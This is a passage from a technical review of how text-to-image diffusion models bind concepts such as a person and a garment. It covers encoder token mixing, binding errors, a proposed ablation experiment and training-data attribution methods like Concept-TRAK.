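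CLIP passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, which can mix the things a prompt names. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", using pairs from 17 animals. They also hid some tokens from the image network after the encoder had processed the whole prompt. In the table, "mixed" means that at least one creature combined both animals.

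| Hidden tokens | Only first animal | Only second animal | Both | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 20.0% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 33.3% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 17.8% |
| "a cat and" | 3.0% | 82.0% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| "and a dog" | 89.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

The last two rows show a clear double dissociation between positions in the prompt. Hiding the words for either the cat or the dog nearly always left the other animal in the image. If people and garments behave the same way, the name and the coat have separate locations where the text enters the image network.

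In the second row, however, every word was hidden and the image network received only the start, end and padding tokens. It still drew at least one of the animals or a mixture 96% of the time, because those tokens had collected information about both. Removing the vectors for "Albert Einstein" might therefore leave some information about him in other tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that information was even more concentrated in SDXL-Turbo, where one special token carried most of the meaning and the words' own vectors were weak.

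With no tokens hidden, the model favoured whichever animal the prompt named first. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the second animal's vector, which also contains information about the first. When they replaced that vector with one from a prompt naming only the second animal, the share of pictures showing only that animal rose from 20% to 30%, so the mixing contributed to the bias. But the share showing both animals fell from 12% to 7%.

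If "raincoat" comes after "Einstein" in the prompt, its vector can contain a trace of him, and the image network might use that trace to match the coat to him. Such mixing also causes errors, but an intervention that removes it from the vectors could also remove the link between the person and the garment.

T5 mixes items less, but its errors can turn an item into something else entirely. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which another word led the models to draw the wrong thing, such as a zebra crossing instead of a zebra near a bus station. They then encoded the affected phrase by itself and put its vectors back into the encoding of the full prompt. In FLUX.1[schnell], this cut the error rate from 94% to 14%, so most of these errors began in the text encoder.

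The same replacement would make a good test for the raincoat. An experimenter could encode "a yellow raincoat" separately and insert its vectors into the two-person prompt. If the image still showed the coat on the right person, the image network would have to link the coat to the person through the order of the tokens or something in the name's vectors, rather than through traces of the name in the coat's vectors.

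### Binding in the image network

Some binding errors may arise later, when the model combines the text with the image. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, studied these errors by using Stable Diffusion 2 to classify existing pictures. They added noise to a picture, had the model estimate that noise under several candidate prompts, and took the prompt with the smallest error as the model's answer. For a picture of a strawberry next to a banana, the candidates would include "a red strawberry and another object" and "a yellow strawberry and another object".

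With fruit in natural colours, the model chose the right colour 21% of the time and the other fruit's colour 64%. With fruit in unnatural colours, such as an orange strawberry, it chose the right colour 61.5% of the time and the other fruit's colour 34%. Fathi and colleagues explain that "strawberry" already implies red, so the word "red" adds little, while "yellow" helps account for the banana. A yellow raincoat could produce the same effect, which is another reason to test with a blue one.

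They also mapped the attention to the word "carrot" in a picture of a carrot and an aubergine. When the prompt said "a purple carrot", the attention moved to the aubergine. They attribute this to cross-attention itself, but the text encoder could also explain it, because in CLIP the vector for "carrot" can take in "purple" from the word before it. Either way, an attention map for "raincoat" could highlight another yellow object, so it would be poor evidence of who is wearing the coat.

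Newer designs still make such mistakes. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) show that Sana, a transformer model with a language model as its text encoder, drew "a blue banana and a green vase" as a yellow banana and a blue vase. They also consider sentences that can be read in two ways without changing the words or their order. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope. Sana receives the same input for both readings, so with the same noise it can produce only one picture.

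To control who has the telescope, Yamaki and colleagues use a rule from an earlier method: wherever the object is, its holder must be too. They treat the attention to each word at position $x$ as a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In one common form of fuzzy logic, the rule for a coat $G$ and its wearer $S$ gives the loss

$$L=-\sum_x\log\big[1-G(x)\,(1-S(x))\big]$$

Suppose the attention to "raincoat" is 0.8 at some position. If the attention to "Einstein" there is 0.9, the bracket is 0.92 and the position adds 0.08 to the loss. If the coat is on Curie and the attention to "Einstein" is 0.1, the bracket is 0.28 and the position adds 1.27. Changing the noisy latent to lower this loss pushes the coat toward Einstein.

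With this rule and a rewritten prompt, the pictures show the girl with the telescope under one reading and the boy with it under the other. Overlap between attention maps may therefore be one way to control the link. But the rewritten prompt also states who has the telescope, so these pictures can't show how much the attention rule contributed. Even if the rule worked, that wouldn't prove that the model normally assigns clothes this way. The position circuits in FLUX.1 suggest that some of the grouping has already happened in the text stream.

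### A two-by-two test

The studies above vary the person, the garment or the link, but separability depends on what happens to one when an experimenter removes another. A suitable experiment would start with four prompts, and so add a second factor to pairs such as the one for Batman:

| | Raincoat | Ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein | "Albert Einstein wearing a yellow raincoat" | "Albert Einstein wearing clothes" |
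| A man | "a man wearing a yellow raincoat" | "a man wearing clothes" |

The experimenter first selects a set of components that matter for Einstein, using prompts other than the four being tested. For each of the four, the model then makes two pictures from the same starting noise, one normally and one with those components ablated. A face-recognition program scores identity from the head alone, and a second program scores the garment with the head covered. This keeps the garment from affecting the identity score and the head from affecting the garment score.

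The ablation has to be the same for all four prompts. Copying in activations from "a man wearing a yellow raincoat", as in a prompt swap, would change nothing in the run that already uses that prompt, so its scores could not fall. Setting the components to their average activation over many unrelated prompts avoids this problem.

Let $\Delta_q(p,g)$ be the fall in score $q$ for person $p$ and garment $g$. With $E$ for Einstein, $M$ for a man, $R$ for the raincoat and $C$ for ordinary clothes, the interaction is

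$$\Gamma_q=\big[\Delta_q(E,R)-\Delta_q(M,R)\big]-\big[\Delta_q(E,C)-\Delta_q(M,C)\big]$$

It measures whether the damage depends on the combination of Einstein and the raincoat, beyond what each contributes separately. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Outcome | Score | $E,R$ | $M,R$ | $E,C$ | $M,C$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Identity | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
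| Separable | Garment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entangled | Identity | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Entangled | Garment | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Shared parts | Garment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the separable outcome, the ablation removes Einstein's face whatever he is wearing and hardly affects the coat. In the entangled outcome, the ablation damages the coat mainly when Einstein is wearing it. The interaction for the garment is then (0.50 − 0.05) − (0 − 0) = 0.45, and the network would seem to represent "Einstein in a raincoat" partly as a unit. The experimenter would have to look at the pictures to confirm this, because an ablation that turned every prompt with his name into a blur would give similar numbers.

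The last row shows that a small interaction is not enough to establish separability. The ablation damages the coat equally on Einstein and on any other man, so $\Gamma$ is zero, even though the components are clearly used for both the person and the garment. A claim of separability requires both a small interaction and a small fall in the garment score.

The experiment also needs the reverse ablation, in which ablating the components selected for the raincoat removes the coat and leaves the face, and a comparison with random sets of components of the same size. A high score has more room to fall than a low one, and this alone can create an interaction, so the result should also hold when the experimenter replaces each score $s$ with its log odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$.

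Showing that an interaction is absent takes many more pictures than finding a large one. If every score is yes or no, the standard error of $\Gamma$ with $n$ pairs of pictures per prompt is at most about $\sqrt{2/n}$, ignoring any gain from the shared noise. With 200 pairs this is 0.10, which is enough to detect an interaction of 0.45. Narrowing the 95% margin to ±0.05 could take about 3,200 pairs per prompt.

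The link needs the prompts with Einstein and Curie. Its score should count only pictures in which both people are recognisable and exactly one of them is wearing the coat, because otherwise a missing coat would look like a failure of binding. If $n_{\text{right}}$ of these pictures have the coat on the person whom the prompt names as the wearer and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ have it on the other, the score is

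$$B=\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}}+n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 pictures qualify before an ablation and 81 of those are correct, so $B=0.90$. After the ablation, 88 qualify and 45 of those are correct, so $B=0.51$. The model would still draw the people and the coat but would have lost the link between them, which would be good evidence that the link has components of its own.

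Half of the pictures should come from each version of the prompt. A damaged model that always put the coat on Einstein would score 1 on the first version and 0 on the second. An experimenter who ran only the first version would conclude that binding was perfect.

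## Tracing a concept back to training images

We can also ask which training images made a model able to draw a given picture, such as Einstein in a yellow raincoat. Training-data attribution tries to answer this by scoring each training image's contribution. Unlike a component of the network, a training image affects a new picture only through the weights it helped to set. Attribution also differs from searching for similar images, which might return a photograph of a stranger in a yellow coat even if the model would have drawn the coat just as well without it.

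### Influence as a retraining experiment

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, define influence by a counterfactual: training images are influential if a model trained without them could no longer generate the picture. For a single image $i$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i=V(\theta_{-i})-V(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights after training on the full training set, $\theta_{-i}$ is its weights after retraining without image $i$, and $V$ is its error on the generated picture. If the error is 0.10 with a certain photograph of Einstein in the training set and 0.13 without it, the photograph's influence is 0.03.

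Measuring an image's effect on the model directly would take one training run per image, and Wang and colleagues consider even repeated retraining of Stable Diffusion too expensive. Randomness in training also obscures the effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed single examples from the training data of a small network and found that the effect was barely distinguishable from the differences between training runs until it was averaged over a very large number of them.

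The definition also has trouble with images that can replace one another. If a model learned Einstein's face from 5,000 photographs, each photograph has almost no influence by this definition, because the other 4,999 remain when it is removed. But removing all of them would probably remove his face. The two-part network in which either part is enough has the same problem.

### Estimating influence from gradients

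Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an image without retraining. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, give the standard formula:

$$I_i=g_V^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

The gradient $g_i$ gives the rate at which the training loss on image $i$ changes with each weight, and $g_V$ does the same for the error on the generated picture. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. The product $H^{-1}g_i$ estimates, up to a constant, how the weights would move if image $i$ were missing, and multiplying by $g_V$ gives the effect of that move on the picture's error.

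Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_i=(2,1)$, $g_V=(1,1)$, and $H$ a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Then $H^{-1}g_i=(0.5,1)$ and the score is 1.5. The image has a larger gradient for the first weight, but the rest of the training set constrains that weight more strongly, so it would move less.

Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net has 860 million weights, so $H$ would have about $7\times10^{17}$ entries. TRAK, a widely used approximation, multiplies every gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, then uses a correspondingly small $H$. The usual diffusion loss also depends on which random noise the researcher adds, which makes the gradients unreliable. D-TRAK therefore takes gradients of the squared length of the model's noise estimate, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert_2^2$, instead of the error in that estimate. Another variant, DAS, starts from the change in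 the noise estimates.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that neural networks often violate this assumption, because developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and because the loss can curve downward in some directions.

### Scoring one concept

TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS score a training image for its effect on a whole picture. For a pencil drawing of the Pokémon character Pikachu, TRAK tends to retrieve pencil drawings of other things. Park and colleagues developed Concept-TRAK to score influence on Pikachu alone. They compare the model's noise estimates for two prompts, such as $c$ = "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and $c_-$ = "pencil drawing", on the same noisy latent:

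$$\delta=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)$$

The difference $\delta$ is what the word "Pikachu" adds, much as classifier-free guidance isolates what a whole prompt adds. The error $V$ in the influence formula then gives way to

$$L_{\text{concept}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+\lambda\delta]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where sg means that the bracket counts as a fixed target when calculating the gradient, and $\lambda$ is a constant that doesn't affect the final ranking. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would push the estimate further toward Pikachu. On the training side, a similar loss shows which changes would push the model's output toward a particular training image. An image scores highly if the two sets of changes agree. For the raincoat picture, $c_-$ could be "a man wearing a yellow raincoat" to score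 influence on Einstein, or "Albert Einstein" to score influence on the coat.

Attribution can be local or global. Local attribution traces a concept as it appears in one picture, so for the concept "dog" in a picture of a bulldog, it retrieves training images of dogs that look like bulldogs. Global attribution traces the concept across all the images the model could generate.

Two further changes make the scores less noisy. Park and colleagues compute each training image's noisy versions with a fixed procedure instead of adding random noise, and they scale the gradient at every denoising step to length 1. In a retrieval test described below, plain TRAK found 4% of the right images. Adding the concept loss raised this to 26%, then the new training loss raised it to 34%, the fixed procedure to 56% and the scaling to 96%. More than half of the improvement came from the last two changes, which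 were added when the method already targeted the concept.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows which training images enabled Stable Diffusion to generate Pikachu, so Park and colleagues began with data for which they could define a correct answer. They trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then used it to generate a red triangle, a combination absent from the training data. A retrieved training image was correct for shape if it showed a triangle and correct for colour if it was red. The table gives the share of correct images among the top ten retrieved.

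| Method | Shape | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| DAS | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The other methods could not have averaged more than 50%. Each gives only one ranking per picture, and since no training image was both red and triangular, each image they retrieved could be right for at most one of the two questions. When the training set did include such images, DAS and D-TRAK were right every time.

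Which concept dominates a whole-picture ranking may be largely accidental. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the same design in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*. D-TRAK retrieved the right colour almost every time but the right shape only 1% of the time. Their own method, which compares how a concept changes the activations during denoising, was right 92% of the time for shape and 94% for colour.

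The test closest to tracing a person in a garment used celebrity portraits. Park and colleagues removed every smiling man with glasses from the training set, then had the model generate images of such men. Concept-TRAK averaged 97% across the three attributes, compared with 67% for DAS. For glasses alone, Concept-TRAK scored 100% and DAS 70%. But the test traced "man", a category that many portraits share, rather than an individual such as Einstein.

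For the retrieval test, Park and colleagues taught 20 new concepts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 from example images, generated pictures of the concepts, and checked whether each method could find the examples among 100,000 images from LAION. They froze the network's weights and trained only a vector for the new word naming each concept, so the examples influenced the pictures through that vector, not through the weights that the influence formula describes. With scores averaged over 256 pictures per concept, DAS did nearly as well as Concept-TRAK (90% against 91%), so Concept-TRAK's advantage is mainly in explaining single pictures.

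### Objects, styles, people and clothes

Park and colleagues also tried prompts that combine an object with a style, using ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 100,000 LAION images. One set combined a cat or dog with graffiti art or stained glass, and the other combined Pikachu or the Simpsons with Van Gogh or Picasso. Each set had 32 pictures for the local test.

| Prompts | Target | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
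|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, local | Object | 93.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| | Style | 91.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Cats and dogs, global | Object | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| | Style | 95.0% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Characters, local | Object | 58.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Style | 58.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Characters, global | Object | 72.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| | Style | 77.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 7.5% |

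Here a retrieved image counted as correct if a vision-language model classified it as containing the concept. Park and colleagues call this a sanity check. An image without Pikachu is probably a wrong answer, but an image that contains him did not necessarily influence the text-to-image model. A simple search for captions containing "Pikachu" could also score well.

An object and a style should be easier to separate than a person and a garment. Training sets contain cats in many styles and graffiti of many subjects, so a model can learn the two concepts from different images. Clothes mostly appear on people, and nearly every photograph of Einstein also shows clothes. From a photograph of a man in a raincoat, the model can learn about coats, men and how a coat hangs on a body, and the photograph's gradient mixes all three.

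Telling one person from others who look similar is also difficult. When Park and colleagues tested five kinds of cat, local accuracy was 93% for domestic cats and 66% for tigers, but only 19% for jaguars, for which the method sometimes retrieved tigers. They suggest that the model may have learned the rare animal partly from similar ones. If so, the tigers were partly correct answers. Similarly, a model may draw Einstein partly from what it learned from photographs of other old men.

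Even an object and a style can be hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on paintings in five styles and scored the object and the style separately. Among the top ten images, 89% had the right style but only 15% had the right object. None of these studies tested a named person in a described garment.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Showing that a retrieved image contains a raincoat is much easier than showing that the model needed that image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual check, which is to retrain a model on many random subsets of its data. For each subset, the researcher adds up the attribution scores of its images, then tests whether these totals rank the retrained models in the right order. Park and colleagues decided against this check because it would take dozens of training runs. Also, a model can still draw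 a common concept when trained without half of that concept's examples, so the images' effects don't add up as the test assumes.

A check that needs less computation removes only the images that a method ranks highest. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, did this for 20 generated pictures at a time. They removed the top 2% of training images for each picture, retrained from scratch and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. For comparison, they also removed random images. A model retrained without a random 40% of the training data still produced very similar pictures, which is strong evidence that images can substitute for one another.

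Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, used the same kind of test on three sets of small images. In the table, 0.5 means removing the chosen images changed the pictures no more than removing random images did, and 1 means the two outcomes were completely distinct. MUCS, by Serrà and colleagues, makes the model unlearn the generated picture and checks which training images it then handles worse. TID, by Liu and colleagues, is a newer method that uses gradients.

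| Method | CIFAR-10 (no prompts) | ArtBench-10 (style labels) | MS-COCO (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search with CLIP | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| Similarity search with DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

On the first two datasets, attribution methods were far better than similarity search. On captioned photographs, the closest case to a text-to-image model, the difference between TID and DINO was small and could be chance. Wang and colleagues also retrained models on about 100,000 captioned photographs. Removing the 4,000 images most similar to the generated picture, as measured by DINO, did more damage than removing TRAK's top 4,000, but less than removing D-TRAK's. Similarity is often a reasonable guide to influence, though the two aren't the same.

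The methods also disagree. Serrà and colleagues found that the top-ranked images of almost any two methods overlapped by less than 35%. Some of this disagreement is error, but *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) notes that even exact rankings can differ if one method measures the effect of full retraining and another measures the effect of a small update to the finished model.

For the raincoat prompt, it would make more sense to remove all pictures of Einstein, or all pictures of raincoats, than single photographs. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of group removal on artistic styles in *GUDA*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on 60 styles, then repeated that training without each of 16 styles in turn. They ranked the 16 styles by how much worse the model accounted for a given picture when that style was missing. Their faster method makes the finished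 model unlearn each style rather than retraining it. It picked the same top style as the retraining for 45.6% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% for guessing.

Their groups do not overlap, and they leave overlap to future work. A photograph of Einstein in a raincoat would belong to both the Einstein group and the raincoat group, and it could be the kind of image that teaches the model the combination.

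### How many pictures of a person a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training images a model needs to learn to draw a recognisable person or style. The ideal experiment would train a series of models, each with a different number of images of the same person. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 images.

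Instead, they compared different people within one trained model. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they searched LAION's captions for each name and used face recognition to count the images that really showed the person. Across all the concepts they studied, only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a concept actually contained it. They then generated 1,000 portraits of each person and measured their similarity to the training photographs. Finally, they ordered the people by number of images and used a statistical test to find the point where similarity first jumped.

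| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

When 15 people rated portraits of 40 celebrities, their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

The method assumes that people differ only in their image counts, and that every image of a person contributes equally to what the model learns. Exceptions show that these assumptions are rough. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 images, but the model drew her well because another 12,177 were captioned "Thandie Newton". Cacee Cobb had 706 images but was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly. Verma and colleagues suggest that a model is less able to connect a name to a face when several people share the picture. Politicians,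 who had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, also had lower thresholds.

These thresholds apply to general training, not to methods that teach a model a new person from a few photographs. The number of training images of Einstein is probably far above them. Verma and colleagues did not study garments, and a threshold for a person can't be used to infer how many pictures must show that person in a raincoat. The examples of red triangles and smiling men with glasses suggest that a model can need no such pictures if it has learned the parts from other images.

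### From influential images to the network

An outsider can trace a picture only to training images that are available. This rules out FLUX.1, whose training set is undisclosed. Even in public collections, some images become unavailable, and Verma and colleagues could download only 74% of the LAION images they looked for. Researchers also search only part of a large collection. Park and colleagues ranked 100,000 images, a tiny fraction of the 2.3 billion in the LAION collection used for the first Stable Diffusion models, so their search may have left out the photographs that most influenced what the model learned about Pikachu.

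Even a complete and correct ranking of the training images wouldn't locate Einstein in the network, because an influence score adds up effects on all the weights. Suppose one photograph contributes 3 through an early layer and −1 through a late one, while another contributes 0 and 2. Both score 2, though they affected different parts of the model. A researcher could report each layer separately, which would show where the photograph's effect on the weights matters for the generated picture. But the model might also use those weights for every other face.

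Zhang and colleagues broke down their scores from the test with triangles and circles by layer and denoising step. Colour and shape had different patterns across the layers, but the evidence for each was spread through the network and over many steps. Like a probe's accuracy, these patterns show which activations are informative, but not which ones produce the colour or the shape.
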